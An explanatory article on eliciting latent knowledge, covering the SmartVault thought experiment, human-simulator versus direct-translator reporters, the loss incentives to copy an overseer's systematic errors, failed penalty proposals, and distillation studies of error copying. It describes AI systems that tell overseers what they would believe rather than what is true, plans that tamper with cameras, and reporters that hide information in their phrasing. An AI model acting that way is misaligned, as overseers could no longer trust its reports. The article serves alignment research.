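# When a capable model learns to predict what its overseer believes rather than what is true

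## Answering what is true and answering what the overseer believes

Developers train many AI models on judgements. A person marks an answer right or wrong, or picks the better of two replies, and training adjusts the model until its outputs fit these judgements. The overseer is the person, group or other model that supplies them. A model can fit the judgements by reporting what is true or by predicting what the overseer would say. These two approaches give different answers only when the overseer is wrong. The difference matters most for models that can work out things their overseers cannot check.

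The standard illustration is a thought experiment from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). A building called the SmartVault guards a diamond with a large array of sensors and actuators that is too complicated for a person to operate well, so an AI system runs it. The system is built around a predictor, a model that takes the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the video the camera will record next. The system searches many action sequences for one whose predicted video looks good by human standards, then carries it out.

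Some sequences lead to a video of the diamond on its pedestal because the diamond is safe, while others lead to the same video because a thief has left a convincing fake or tampered with the camera. A person watching the video can't tell these cases apart, but the predictor must represent the trick somewhere in its computation to forecast that the camera will go on showing a diamond after the theft. ARC therefore considers questioning the predictor through a second output, the reporter, which takes a question such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and returns an answer.

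People supply the answers that train the reporter. To make sure their labels are right, they choose easy scenes, in which a weak AI controls the actuators and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will keep answering correctly in scenes that nobody can follow, but that depends on which computation it has learnt.

### Two reporters

Christiano and colleagues define the two computations precisely by assuming that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables in which each depends on certain others with definite probabilities. The predictor's variables might record what is at each point (x, y, z) in space. The human's variables are coarser, and one of them is the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

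The direct translator starts from the predictor's final probabilities for all its variables in the scene. It finds the diamond's position, checks which of the human's categories that position falls under, sets the human variable to match, and reads off the answer. More generally, a direct translator is a model that answers with what it has worked out about the world, in terms the overseer understands.

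The human simulator answers with what the human overseer would conclude from what the overseer can see. It uses only the first part of the video, the actions, and the predicted rest of the video. It runs the human's own inference on these to fill in the human's variables, then reads the answer from those variables.

If the diamond sits untouched, both reporters answer "yes". If a thief carries it off in full view, both answer "no". If the thief leaves a good fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator "yes". Training never includes that last scene, or at least never with a correct label, so both reporters pass. The forum post *ELK Proposal* gives the reason in the simulator's case: it reproduces the very process that made the labels. (Any mistakes in the labels would count in its favour.)

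Christiano and colleagues make the phrase "in terms the overseer understands" exact with a toy world, Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The humans in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects, such as one that stays still or one that drifts diagonally. Suppose the question is how likely a drifting object is to be at a given place and time. The direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes up such an object and adds together the probabilities of all the cell histories in which that pattern appears there at that time. The human simulator instead reduces each history to block counts, works out which objects a human would infer from them, and reports the resulting probability.

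A direct translator can still be wrong, because it reports the model's best guess, which may be false. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes truthful answers, which match the world, from honest ones, which match what the model considers most probable. The paper proves that the two coincide in suitable environments, once a model is capable enough and has enough information. It also generalises the human simulator to an evaluation simulator, which gives the evaluator's best guess whether or not the evaluator is a person. In the paper's example, a model is trained on an engineer's verdicts about whether code is correct. Even if every verdict is right, the model may have learnt either to recognise correct code or to predict the engineer, and the two differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch.

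The definition of a human simulator does not require it to see the theft and hide it to please its judges. Another forum post, *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, argues that the reporter reasons for itself, much as a person would, without using what the predictor has worked out or trying to look good to people. On this reading the name is a little misleading, since such a reporter need not contain a model of a human. Christiano and colleagues also discuss a version that does contain one and gives the same wrong answers. The predictor probably needs a good model of human behaviour for its own forecasts, and the reporter could use that model.

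If the SmartVault chooses its actions based on the reporter's answers, and the reporter errs wherever a person would, then plans that fool people will score well. The search for plans will therefore favour tampering, even without any intent to deceive.

Language models have no vault and usually no separate reporter, but the distinction still applies to them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the worry that a model's internal features track the truth while its outputs are tailored to what the evaluator can observe. There is some evidence that models contain such knowledge. The paper cites earlier work in which models could estimate whether their own answers were likely to be correct, and other work that recovered truth-related information from a model's internal activity without using labels. This evidence suggests that direct translation is possible, but not that training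 is likely to produce it.

### Distillation as a test bed

The cases of interest are awkward to study with a human overseer, because they are the ones in which the overseer is wrong and doesn't notice. Experimenters would do better with an overseer whose mistakes they already know, which knowledge distillation provides.

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, usually to reduce the compute needed to run the model. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which gave the method its name, aimed to get the performance of a large network, or of several networks averaged together, from a small one. On images of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors. A small network made 146 when trained on the correct labels alone and 74 when also trained to match the large network's probabilities.

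The teacher's answers can reach the student in either of two forms. A hard label names a single answer: "yes". A soft label gives a probability for every possible answer: "yes" 0.8, "no" 0.2. The student's own output is a list of probabilities too, and training tries to lower the cross-entropy between the label and that output:

loss = −Σ p(i) ln q(i)

Here p(i) is the probability that the label gives to answer i, q(i) is the student's probability for the same answer, and the sum runs over all the answers. A hard label puts p = 1 on the answer it names and 0 on the rest, so the loss shrinks to −ln q for that one answer. Suppose the teacher gives 0.8 to "yes, the diamond is there":

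| Student's probability for "yes" | Loss against the soft label | Loss against the hard label "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

The soft label pulls the student to 0.8 and penalises it for going further, while the hard label keeps pulling it towards certainty. The formula does not include the diamond's actual location.

That contrast depends on the hard label always being the teacher's most probable answer. Language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. In *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) define the hard label as a token drawn at random from the teacher's probabilities. In the example, "yes" would come up eight times in ten and "no" twice. A student at 0.60 would have a loss of 0.51 for each "yes" and 0.92 for each "no", or 0.59 on average,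 the same as the soft-label loss. With unlimited data, the same student is therefore best under both kinds of label, but Wang and colleagues point out that the two can still produce different students when data and the student's capacity are limited.

Hinton and colleagues also soften the teacher's probabilities before the student learns from them. They divide the raw scores behind the probabilities by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.67 and 0.33. Where they know the correct answers, they add a second term to the loss that rewards the student for giving them. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) leaves this term out of its main experiments to separate the teacher's influence from that of the true labels. Training without the term is also closer to the overseer's situation, since nobody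 has the correct answers in the hard cases.

This setup is a useful test bed because experimenters can give the teacher every test item, check its answers against an answer key, and list the items it gets wrong. They then tally the student's answers on those items.

### Copying the teacher and being right

Fidelity is how closely a student's predictions match its teacher's on new inputs, whether or not the teacher is right. Accuracy is how often the predictions match the truth. Take ten yes-or-no questions, of which the teacher gets 1 to 7 right and 8 to 10 wrong, and four possible students:

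| Student | Accuracy | Fidelity | Teacher's errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A repeats the teacher on every question | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 3 |
| B gets every question right | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| C gets only 8 and 9 wrong | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 3 |
| D gets only 5, 6 and 7 wrong | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

A behaves as a human simulator would, and B as a direct translator with perfect knowledge would. A and D have the same accuracy but differ in almost every other way. C is more accurate than its teacher but still repeats two of the teacher's three mistakes, which its accuracy alone would not reveal. The last column, agreement on errors, is the most direct evidence of whether a student has learnt to report what is true or what its teacher believes.

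Even so, agreement doesn't prove copying. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three models, trained independently of one another, with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 75% model must agree with the 95% model on at least 70% of items because both are so often right, while the 55% model can agree with it on at most 60%. To test for copying, they distil a second student from a different teacher by the same procedure. If that student matches the original teacher just as well, the agreement comes from both students being good at the task.

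Shared mistakes need a similar check, because there are some questions that every model gets wrong. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) measures agreement with the teacher separately on the items the teacher gets right and the items it gets wrong, then subtracts a control model's agreement from each figure. One control has the teacher's starting weights but trains independently, with the data in a different order. Another is distilled from a dummy teacher that gives every answer the same probability. If a control repeats one of the teacher's three errors and student C repeats two, distillation accounts for only one of student C's two.

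The two measures diverge in practice as well as in made-up examples. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) notes earlier findings that fidelity is often lower than expected, and that higher fidelity does not necessarily mean better performance on new data. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between fidelity and performance. However, it measured fidelity by how similar the teacher's and student's written responses were, which is a looser measure than counting shared answers.

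### How far a model teacher resembles a human overseer

A model can outdo its overseer by seeing more or by inferring more from the same data. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the latter with a drone that streams laser range readings to a human who can't interpret them. The SmartVault is largely a case of this kind, since the human watches the video and has the list of actions. Ordinary distillation resembles these cases more closely than it first appears, because teacher and student typically receive the same input. It is less useful for understanding overseers who lack the data altogether.

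A bigger problem is that most distillation trains a weak student on a strong teacher's outputs, whereas in the SmartVault the model being trained is the more capable one. Wang and colleagues, for instance, go from 7 billion parameters to 3 billion and from 8 billion to 1 billion. A small student may fail to copy its teacher's mistakes because it lacks the capacity, and a stronger model would not have that limitation. But a student that starts from random weights has no knowledge independent of the teacher's, whereas the reporter is attached to a predictor that already represents what happened to the diamond. The first difference could make the reporter more likely than an ordinary student to copy mistakes, and the second could make it less likely, so results from ordinary distillation don't transfer directly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) reversed the usual arrangement in *Weak-to-Strong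 Generalization* by training strong models on weak models' labels.

The teacher in these experiments is a smaller model rather than a human. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if they learn from human data as current ones do. Today's models have not had similar practice at predicting a smaller model's errors, so imitating the overseer's errors may be easier with a human overseer than the experiments suggest. Human errors may also be of a different type. And the text that language models learn from already contains, at least indirectly, good human answers to many of the test questions, which makes the truth easier to draw out than knowledge no human has written down. Burns and colleagues think both imitation and this leakage could make their results too optimistic. As one check, they propose having third-grade children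 supervise the strongest models and seeing whether the results resemble those from weak model supervisors.

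## What training on an overseer's labels rewards

When an overseer gives answer i with probability p(i) and a model gives it probability q(i), the cross-entropy loss splits into two parts:

−Σ p(i) ln q(i) = −Σ p(i) ln p(i) + Σ p(i) ln (p(i) / q(i))

The first sum on the right depends only on the overseer, so the model can't change it. The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the overseer's. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. So for each question, the loss is lowest when the model outputs the overseer's label probabilities, however often those labels are false.

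When one of several overseers, chosen at random, labels each input, the best-fitting model gives each answer the mean of the overseers' probabilities for it, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) show in *Transcendence*. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. Real models often don't reach this average, but training still pushes them towards it.

### An overseer who is right 80% of the time

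On yes-or-no questions, an overseer can reach 80% accuracy in very different ways. One overseer has a 0.8 chance of being right on every question and slips at random. Another is always right on four-fifths of the questions and always wrong on the rest, which share some visible feature, such as a reflection in the camera lens. The best-fitting models for these two overseers differ sharply:

| | Random errors | Errors on a recognisable 20% |
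|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gives the true answer | 0.8 on every question | 1 on most questions, 0 on the recognisable 20% |
| Accuracy of its top answer | 100% | 80% |
| Its average loss | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average loss of a model that always gives the truth 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the overseer's labelling errors are random, the model's top answer is always true, so the model is more accurate than the overseer. But the model repeats every error that follows a pattern, because continuing to favour the truth would give it a higher loss.

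The 100% figure assumes that the model gives its top answer. If it samples from its probabilities instead, it is wrong one time in five, as often as the overseer. Zhang and colleagues prove that a best-fitting model used this way can't beat the best expert it learnt from. To do so, it needs a lower temperature, which shifts probability towards the top answer. In their chess experiments, models that learnt from players rated up to 1,000 or up to 1,300 played at about 1,500 once the temperature was close to zero. A model that learnt from players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of diversity in its data.

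The truth can be the overseer's most likely answer even if the overseer is usually wrong. Suppose the overseer picks at random among all n possible answers with probability ρ, and otherwise answers correctly. It then gives the true answer with probability 1 − ρ + ρ/n and each wrong answer with probability ρ/n. With ten possible answers and ρ = 8/9, the overseer is right only 20% of the time, but it gives each wrong answer less than 9% of the time.

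A crowd can have the same effect. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, simulated experts who each knew 20% of a set of invented facts and held false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 of them got more than 80% of the facts right. Each expert repeats the same false beliefs every time, so a model trained on only one would learn them, but the false beliefs of many experts cancel out because each expert is wrong in a different way.

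Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share their misconceptions, and then the majority is wrong. The true answer can still be the most common one if people mostly write about what they know. Suppose nine out of ten labellers share a mistake. If all ten label equally often, the wrong answer gets 0.9 of the labels. If the one who knows better supplies ten times as many labels on that topic as each of the others, the true answer gets 10/19 of them, or about 0.53.

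### When copying an error pays

The 80% example assumes that the model can recognise the overseer's weak spot without becoming more complicated. In practice it has to learn the pattern, which adds complexity. We can compare this added complexity with the improvement in fit by measuring both in bits. Describing the model takes some number of bits, and encoding each label takes a further −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability the model gave that label. Training a neural network doesn't literally minimise this total, but the total is a useful picture of the trade-off between fitting the labels and staying simple.

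Suppose 200 of 10,000 labels are systematically wrong, and on those 200 a truthful model gives the overseer's wrong answer probability 0.1, while a simulator of the overseer gives it 0.9. Encoding each wrong label then takes 3.32 bits with the truthful model and 0.15 with the simulator. If the two models give the same probabilities on the other 9,800 labels, the simulator saves 3.17 bits on each of the 200 errors, or about 630 bits. The simulator therefore gives a shorter total description of the labels if describing the overseer's error rule takes fewer than about 630 extra bits.

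Many rules are far shorter than that. If the model already represents 1,000 features of a scene, and the overseer errs whenever two particular features occur together, specifying those two features takes about 19 bits. If the errors follow no pattern, the model can predict them only by listing them, and picking out 200 items from 10,000 takes about 1,410 bits. The list would take more bits than it saves, and it would be useless on new questions.

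The 630-bit saving depends on how confident the models are. If the truthful model assigns the wrong answer a probability of 0.4 and the simulator assigns it 0.6, the saving is only 117 bits. The amount of data matters even more. With a million labels and the same 2% error rate, the saving grows to about 63,000 bits, while the error rule takes no longer to describe. More labels of the same quality therefore strengthen the incentive to copy the overseer's errors, and eventually the saving exceeds the number of bits needed to describe even a very complicated error rule.

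The rule may also be easy to learn because the model already has most of it. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Paul Christiano considers an AI that learns to do some task, such as making money, and to answer questions about what is happening in the world. He gives two reasons why it might learn to predict human answers instead of answering honestly. First, prediction gets a lower loss when the labels contain predictable errors. Second, an AI whose task already involves predicting people can reuse that machinery, but it may need new machinery to put its own view of the world into natural language. It could take millions of bits to describe fully how people misjudge a scene, but a reporter attached to a model that already contains this description only needs to point to it.

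Even a labelling error caused by a freak accident can count as systematic if the model knows enough to predict it. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article on the website Arbital, one person puts objects in front of an AI's webcam and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry. One day the second person slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on display. A model that knew about the banana peel could predict that label, even though nothing about strawberries explains it. The causes run from the strawberry to the person's perception, then to the finger and the button, and a concept of something later in this chain fits the labels better than the concept of a strawberry. The article notes that the problem might not appear until the AI understands the later links. Until then the errors look random to it, so a weaker model's good behaviour doesn't guarantee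 that a stronger one will behave the same way.

### Keeping errors out of the labels

The appendix on data errors in ARC's 2021 report starts from the strict requirement that the data contain no systematic errors, since any such error gives the human simulator a lower loss than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues then relax this requirement, because a few errors won't matter if training has some built-in preference for the direct translator. In the terms used above, a head start of 190 bits would outweigh about 60 systematic errors at 3.17 bits each. Because this limit is a fixed number of errors, the tolerable error rate falls as the dataset grows.

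The appendix suggests several ways to stay within such a margin:

- **Penalise only clear mistakes.** Under ordinary imitation, an honest answer loses out whenever it differs from the person's, even in some arbitrary detail. Developers could instead show the person two answers and penalise one only if it is unambiguously worse. The drawback is that many bad answers escape. If the diamond stays put, a reporter that gave this a 10% chance is not unambiguously worse than one that gave it 90%.
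- **Have an AI raise doubts.** A critic points out how the person might be wrong. If the person then declines to judge, the only loss is one label. Christiano and colleagues concede that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might be able to make a person doubt anything.
- **Learn from fewer labels.** If 10,000 labels are enough to train an honest reporter, it can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. But some shortcuts to faster learning, such as sharing parameters with the predictor, may themselves favour the human simulator.
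- **Recheck influential labels.** Developers could look for the few labels that most affect the reporter's answers in scenes where the two reporters disagree, then correct or discard them.

Rechecking works best when only a few labels are bad. In the example with 200 errors, each error accounts for about 3 of the 630 bits, so removing any one would change little, and none would stand out.

For a billion labels, the required error rate is about one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues think people could reach it with enough care, at least if they choose easy questions. They treat data errors as a secondary problem because even perfect labels might produce a human simulator.

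### When every label is right

If the overseer never errs in training, the human simulator and the direct translator have the same loss. Which one training finds depends on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in preference among solutions that fit the data equally well. Christiano reports that many machine-learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect this bias to favour honesty in smart enough models. On this view, saying what it believes is a natural thing for a model to learn. But predicting what a person would say is also natural, and *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (Christiano, 2021) explains why it might be the simpler of the two.

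Christiano expresses what the human simulator and the direct translator do in two formulas, for a question q about some observations:

predicted human answer = Answer(q, P(s | observations))

intended answer = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | observations)))

Here s is a state of the world as a person would describe it, and P is the person's probability for it given the observations. The AI has its own descriptions s′ and probabilities P′. The function c converts the AI's descriptions into the person's, for instance by grouping particles into objects or sorting plants into trees and shrubs. The Answer function then turns the result into words.

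Specifying the intended answer requires the conversion c, while specifying the predicted human answer requires the person's world model. Christiano suspects that c takes more words to specify. People may have arrived at their world model by looking for simple models that predict well, but nothing similar keeps c simple. He says he isn't very confident in this argument.

Christiano had already proposed a training scheme to remove the advantage of predicting people. The scheme first specifies the translation, leaving a gap in the AI's world model where the description of human behaviour would go. It then fills the gap so that the human answers the model predicts agree with its honest ones on a small set of questions with correct answers. The translation narrows down what can go in the gap, so filling it takes fewer bits, which partly offsets the bits used to specify the translation. Christiano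 concluded that the scheme probably fails when the AI's world model differs greatly from the human one, because the person's world model may still take fewer bits to specify than c. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of work with Christiano on the same scheme, identifies many other problems and patches some of them.

### Penalties meant to favour the direct translator

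Instead of relying on the learner's existing bias, developers could add to it. They would train the reporter to minimise

answer loss + λ × penalty

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With perfect labels the first term is equal for both reporters, so the one with the smaller penalty wins. Christiano and colleagues test each candidate penalty by trying to imagine a predictor for which it would pick the wrong reporter. Such a counterexample shows that the penalty can fail, not that it usually would. They want a method that works in the worst case, and Christiano put the chance that one exists at about 50%.

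**Complexity.** A penalty on complexity can favour the human simulator, even though the simulator has to contain a person's whole picture of the world and a way of reasoning with it, while the direct translator is more like a dictionary with an entry for each human concept. The human picture has a fixed size, but the dictionary entries grow with the detail of the predictor's picture. If the predictor represents a room as atoms or fields, the entry for "person" has to specify which arrangements of them count as a person. In the Game of Life example, the translator must store every cell in the pattern that makes up an object, so its length grows in proportion to the pattern. The rules people use to predict the object's behaviour grow more slowly, so the human simulator is simpler once the objects are large enough.

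A penalty on computation time might favor the translator. The simulator must run a person's inference over the whole scene to answer even one question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, looking up the answer may mean reading a great many of them, and the simulator's inference may be quick if the training questions are easy. Harder questions don't necessarily help, because neither reporter could answer some of them, such as what an encrypted message says. Still, Christiano and colleagues find this penalty more promising than the one on complexity, because they can't rule out a set of training questions that makes simulation slower than translation.

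The simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, while the translator can use earlier results. Developers could therefore penalize the reporter for all the computation used to produce whatever it reads. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen that later rips. The translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator also needs the predictor to compute whether the rip will show on camera.

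In the counterexample, a thief tampers perfectly with the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. At that point the predictor has not yet computed whether the diamond will be stolen, but it can already predict that a person will believe it is safe. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be there or that a person will think so. The penalty rewards this shortcut if it ever saves time in training.

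**Variability of answers.** The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later offered prizes for new ideas, and its *ELK prize results* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) describes the main families among 197 proposals. One idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since the simulator gives the same answers whenever the video is the same. But a reporter could use that state as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds that a person would consider consistent with the video, then describe that world. Its answers would vary as much as desired without tracking what happened to the diamond.

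Other proposals from the report and the prize contest run into similar trouble:

| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise reporters that work with many predictors | A dictionary written for one predictor produces gibberish with another | A simulator can check which predictor it has, and answer with nonsense if it is the wrong one |
| Penalise inconsistent answers across similar scenes | A simulator reports tampering only in the scene where a person could see it | A reporter can work out which answers would look consistent to a person |
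| Penalise abrupt changes in answers | As a fake screen goes up faster, a simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe" when the movement fits between two frames | If the predictor stores its picture as sentences, adding "not" is a small change that should reverse the answer |
| Reward answers that help another AI with some task | True answers carry useful information in a simple form | A reporter can encode information in its phrasing, or in answers that nobody can check |
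| Compress the predictor's state until it no longer reveals what the camera shows | The translator can still answer, but the simulator has nothing to work from | The compression step can run the human simulator and store its conclusions |

Some of these failures require stronger assumptions than others. A model can almost always vary the wording of an answer, but a hidden code is much harder to compute once developers strip out the wording and require consistent answers. The Alignment Research Center considered it a substantial extra assumption that a model could compute such a code, so it awarded prizes to proposals that only such a code could defeat.

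Several of the reporters in these counterexamples are not strictly human simulators. For example, the one that picks a possible world at random gives answers that no person watching the video would reliably give. Getting rid of the human simulator therefore doesn't leave the direct translator as the only candidate. The forum post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* makes the same point about reporters that reason for themselves. Many could use concepts somewhat different from a person's and still answer every question a person can. The post argues that with perfect labels, a learner would more likely learn to work out the answers than to predict people's answers, because prediction adds a step. Prediction becomes more likely as more human biases show up in the labels.

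Some of the alternatives are easy to dismiss, such as a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it answers "banana". Christiano and colleagues, who give this example, expect any realistic preference for simplicity to exclude it. A reporter that does its own reasoning is harder to exclude, since it may well be simpler than the direct translator. It need not share its overseer's mistakes, so it could score low on agreement on errors. But training on questions that people can answer does little to make it better than people at questions they can't.

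## How closely students copy their teachers

A student gets the lowest loss by matching its teacher exactly, mistakes included. Real students usually fall short of this, sometimes by a wide margin. If a model avoids its overseer's errors only because training stopped short of a good fit, better training could make it reproduce them.

### Measuring the match

Researchers mostly use two measures of fidelity. Top-1 agreement is the share of test items on which the student's most probable answer is also the teacher's. Predictive KL divergence compares all the probabilities: it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's, averaged over the test items. The two measures can point in opposite directions, as two yes-or-no questions show:

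| Teacher's probability for "yes" | Student's probability for "yes" | Same top answer? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.49 | No | 0.0008 |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | Yes | 1.18 |

In the first row, the student's probability is almost identical to the teacher's but falls on the other side of the decision threshold, so their answers differ. In the second, the student gives the same answer as the teacher but with more confidence. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) separates measures of the whole distribution from measures of the final decision because a student can be about as accurate as its teacher and still differ a lot in how reliable its stated confidence is.

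Agreement also needs a baseline, because accurate models often agree without any copying. Stanton and colleagues get one from their second student, distilled from an independent teacher. For example, if a teacher's own student agrees with it on 86% of items and the second student agrees with it on 84%, learning from this particular teacher accounts for only about two percentage points. In Stanton and colleagues' results on photographs, students of a different teacher often came nearly as close to the original teacher as its own student did.

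### Identical networks, different answers

Stanton and colleagues began with MNIST, an easy dataset of handwritten digits. They trained the teacher, a small LeNet-5 network, on only 200 images, because with the full training set every network would have scored over 99% and left almost no mistakes to copy. The teacher got 84% to 86% of the test images right. They then trained a second LeNet-5 on the teacher's outputs for 60,000 digits, and in some runs for up to about 700,000 further images of handwritten characters. With enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of the test set.

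The teacher was wrong on at least 14% of the test images, and the student disagreed with it on less than 1%. So the student must have repeated more than 90% of the teacher's errors, even though a network of the same design can avoid nearly all of them when trained on true labels.

The outcome was quite different on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Teacher and student were both ResNet-56, a much deeper network, so the student could in principle reproduce the teacher exactly. This arrangement is called self-distillation. As the team added images from a generator trained on CIFAR-100, agreement between student and teacher on the test set rose but stayed below 80%.

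With few images, the student was more accurate than its teacher, but as its fidelity rose, its accuracy fell towards the teacher's, since a perfect copy cannot be more accurate than the original. When the teacher was instead an ensemble that averaged the predictions of three networks, it was much more accurate than a single network trained alone, and the student's accuracy rose slightly with its fidelity. Even with ensembles, the student that matched its teacher best was not always the most accurate.

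The gap is not peculiar to small photographs. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, students agreed with a single teacher on 85.5% of test images and with an ensemble of five on 88.4%. The team also trained networks to rate film reviews from the IMDB website as positive or negative. With only two possible answers, the published accuracies and agreement are enough to work out how many of the teacher's errors the student repeated:

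| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Agreement | Teacher's errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% | 65% |
| Three networks | 81.8% | 81.1% | 89.8% | 74% |
| Five networks | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% | 77% |

The student of the single network corrected about a third of its teacher's errors but made nearly as many new ones, so it was only slightly more accurate overall. Distillation may not have caused all the errors they share, because each review has only one possible wrong answer, and any two models that misjudge it will give the same one.

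### Too little data

Lack of capacity is an unlikely reason for a student's failure to copy its teacher. In self-distillation the student has the same architecture as the teacher, so it has the capacity it needs. When Stanton and colleagues doubled the depth of students learning from ensembles, agreement rose by only two or three percentage points. That left two possible explanations. The student might match the teacher on the training images but see too few of them to learn what the teacher does on other images, or it might fail to match the teacher even on the training images.

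To test the first, they tried many ways of altering the training images, with an ensemble of five models as the teacher. With ordinary flips and crops, at a temperature of 4, the student agreed with the teacher on 84.5% of the test set. The best method, which blends pairs of images and has the teacher label the blend, gave 86% agreement. Adding images of random noise or photographs of house numbers lowered both fidelity and accuracy.

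The students may have matched the teacher poorly because they learnt from images it had already been trained on. A ResNet-56 classifies almost all of its own training images correctly and with high confidence, so its outputs on them reveal little about how it errs on new ones. The team therefore split the CIFAR-100 training set in two and trained the teacher on one half. Students that learnt from the teacher's outputs on the other half matched it better than students that learnt from its outputs on the half it was trained on, although they were less accurate. Even the best agreement was only about 85%.

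More data and fresher data both helped a little, but neither brought the result close to the 99% on MNIST. Changing the temperature, which adds no data, helped about as much.

### Failed optimisation

The second candidate fared better. With 50,000 generated images in the training set, the self-distilled student agreed with its teacher on only 95% of the images it had trained on. With rotations, vertical flips and colour changes combined, agreement on the training images dropped to 60%. Yet that combination produced better agreement on the test set than some gentler methods that the student could fit more closely. Varied images give the student more information about the teacher but also make the teacher harder to match.

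Stanton and colleagues then switched to ResNet-20, a smaller network, in self-distillation. Student and teacher agreed on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83.3% after 5,000 passes, which is far more than usual. Adam, a popular alternative to the standard training algorithm, did worse.

In self-distillation, the teacher's own weights are a known perfect solution, so the experimenters started the student from a blend of those weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter of the blend or less, the trained student matched the teacher poorly. At 37.5%, it agreed with the teacher on almost every training image. The network could represent the teacher, and ordinary training could reach that solution from nearby, but from a random start it got stuck at a different one.

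Starting students from the teacher's initial weights didn't help. They agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for students that started from random weights. Stanton and colleagues concluded that optimisation was a root cause of the poor copying.

### Why students exaggerate their teachers' confidence

Comparing probabilities item by item shows where students differ from their teachers, which an average agreement of 80% does not. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison and found that students tend to exaggerate their teachers' high or low confidence. When an image teacher gave its top answer a low probability, the student usually gave that answer an even lower one. In most of the language tasks, when teachers gave their top answer a high probability, students gave it a higher one.

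The underconfidence appeared on test images in all 18 combinations of dataset and network tested, and on training images in most of them. The exceptions include four language settings in which the teacher and student had different designs, which showed no meaningful pattern. In four image settings, students were also less sure where the teacher was confident, which is the opposite of exaggeration.

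Their explanation starts from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce the loss. Data vary more in some directions than in others. In photographs, for example, overall brightness might vary a great deal and some fine texture only slightly. In linear regression, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, the weights start at zero and grow at a different rate in each direction. After training for time t, the model has learnt this fraction of what the labels contain along a direction of strength λ:

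1 − exp(−λt)

(In the mathematics, λ is an eigenvalue of the matrix that records how similar each pair of training examples is.) The model learns strong directions early and weak ones late, and training normally stops before the weak ones are complete. A student that learns from this teacher's outputs can learn only a fraction of that fraction. If the teacher trained for time T and the student for time t, the student's share is

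(1 − exp(−λT)) × (1 − exp(−λt))

Take a strong direction with λ = 1 and a weak one with λ = 0.1, and let the teacher train for time 10:

| | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, after time 10 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Student, after time 10 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Student, after time 30 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Student, after time 50 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

With equal training, the student learns the strong pattern as well as the teacher but only two-thirds as much of the weak one. Nagarajan and colleagues prove more generally that whenever teacher and student have learnt a strong pattern equally well, the student has learnt less of any weaker one. The proof covers only linear regression, but they saw the same tendency in the weights of small neural networks.

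Teachers learn weak directions poorly and students learn them worse, which can make a student more accurate than its teacher when the training labels contain random errors. Earlier work had found that such errors lie mostly along weak directions. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave a random wrong label to 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images, the teacher scored 69.8% on the test set and its identical student scored 72.7%.

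But weak directions in the data can hold true patterns as well as noise. A student whose teacher had fitted only half of the training set did worse than a student trained on the true labels. On ImageNet, where the teacher got 78% of its own training images right, self-distillation brought no gain. Whether a student drops a pattern depends on how strong the pattern is in the data, not on whether it is true. On this account, an overseer's mistake that follows a strong pattern would be among the first things a model learns.

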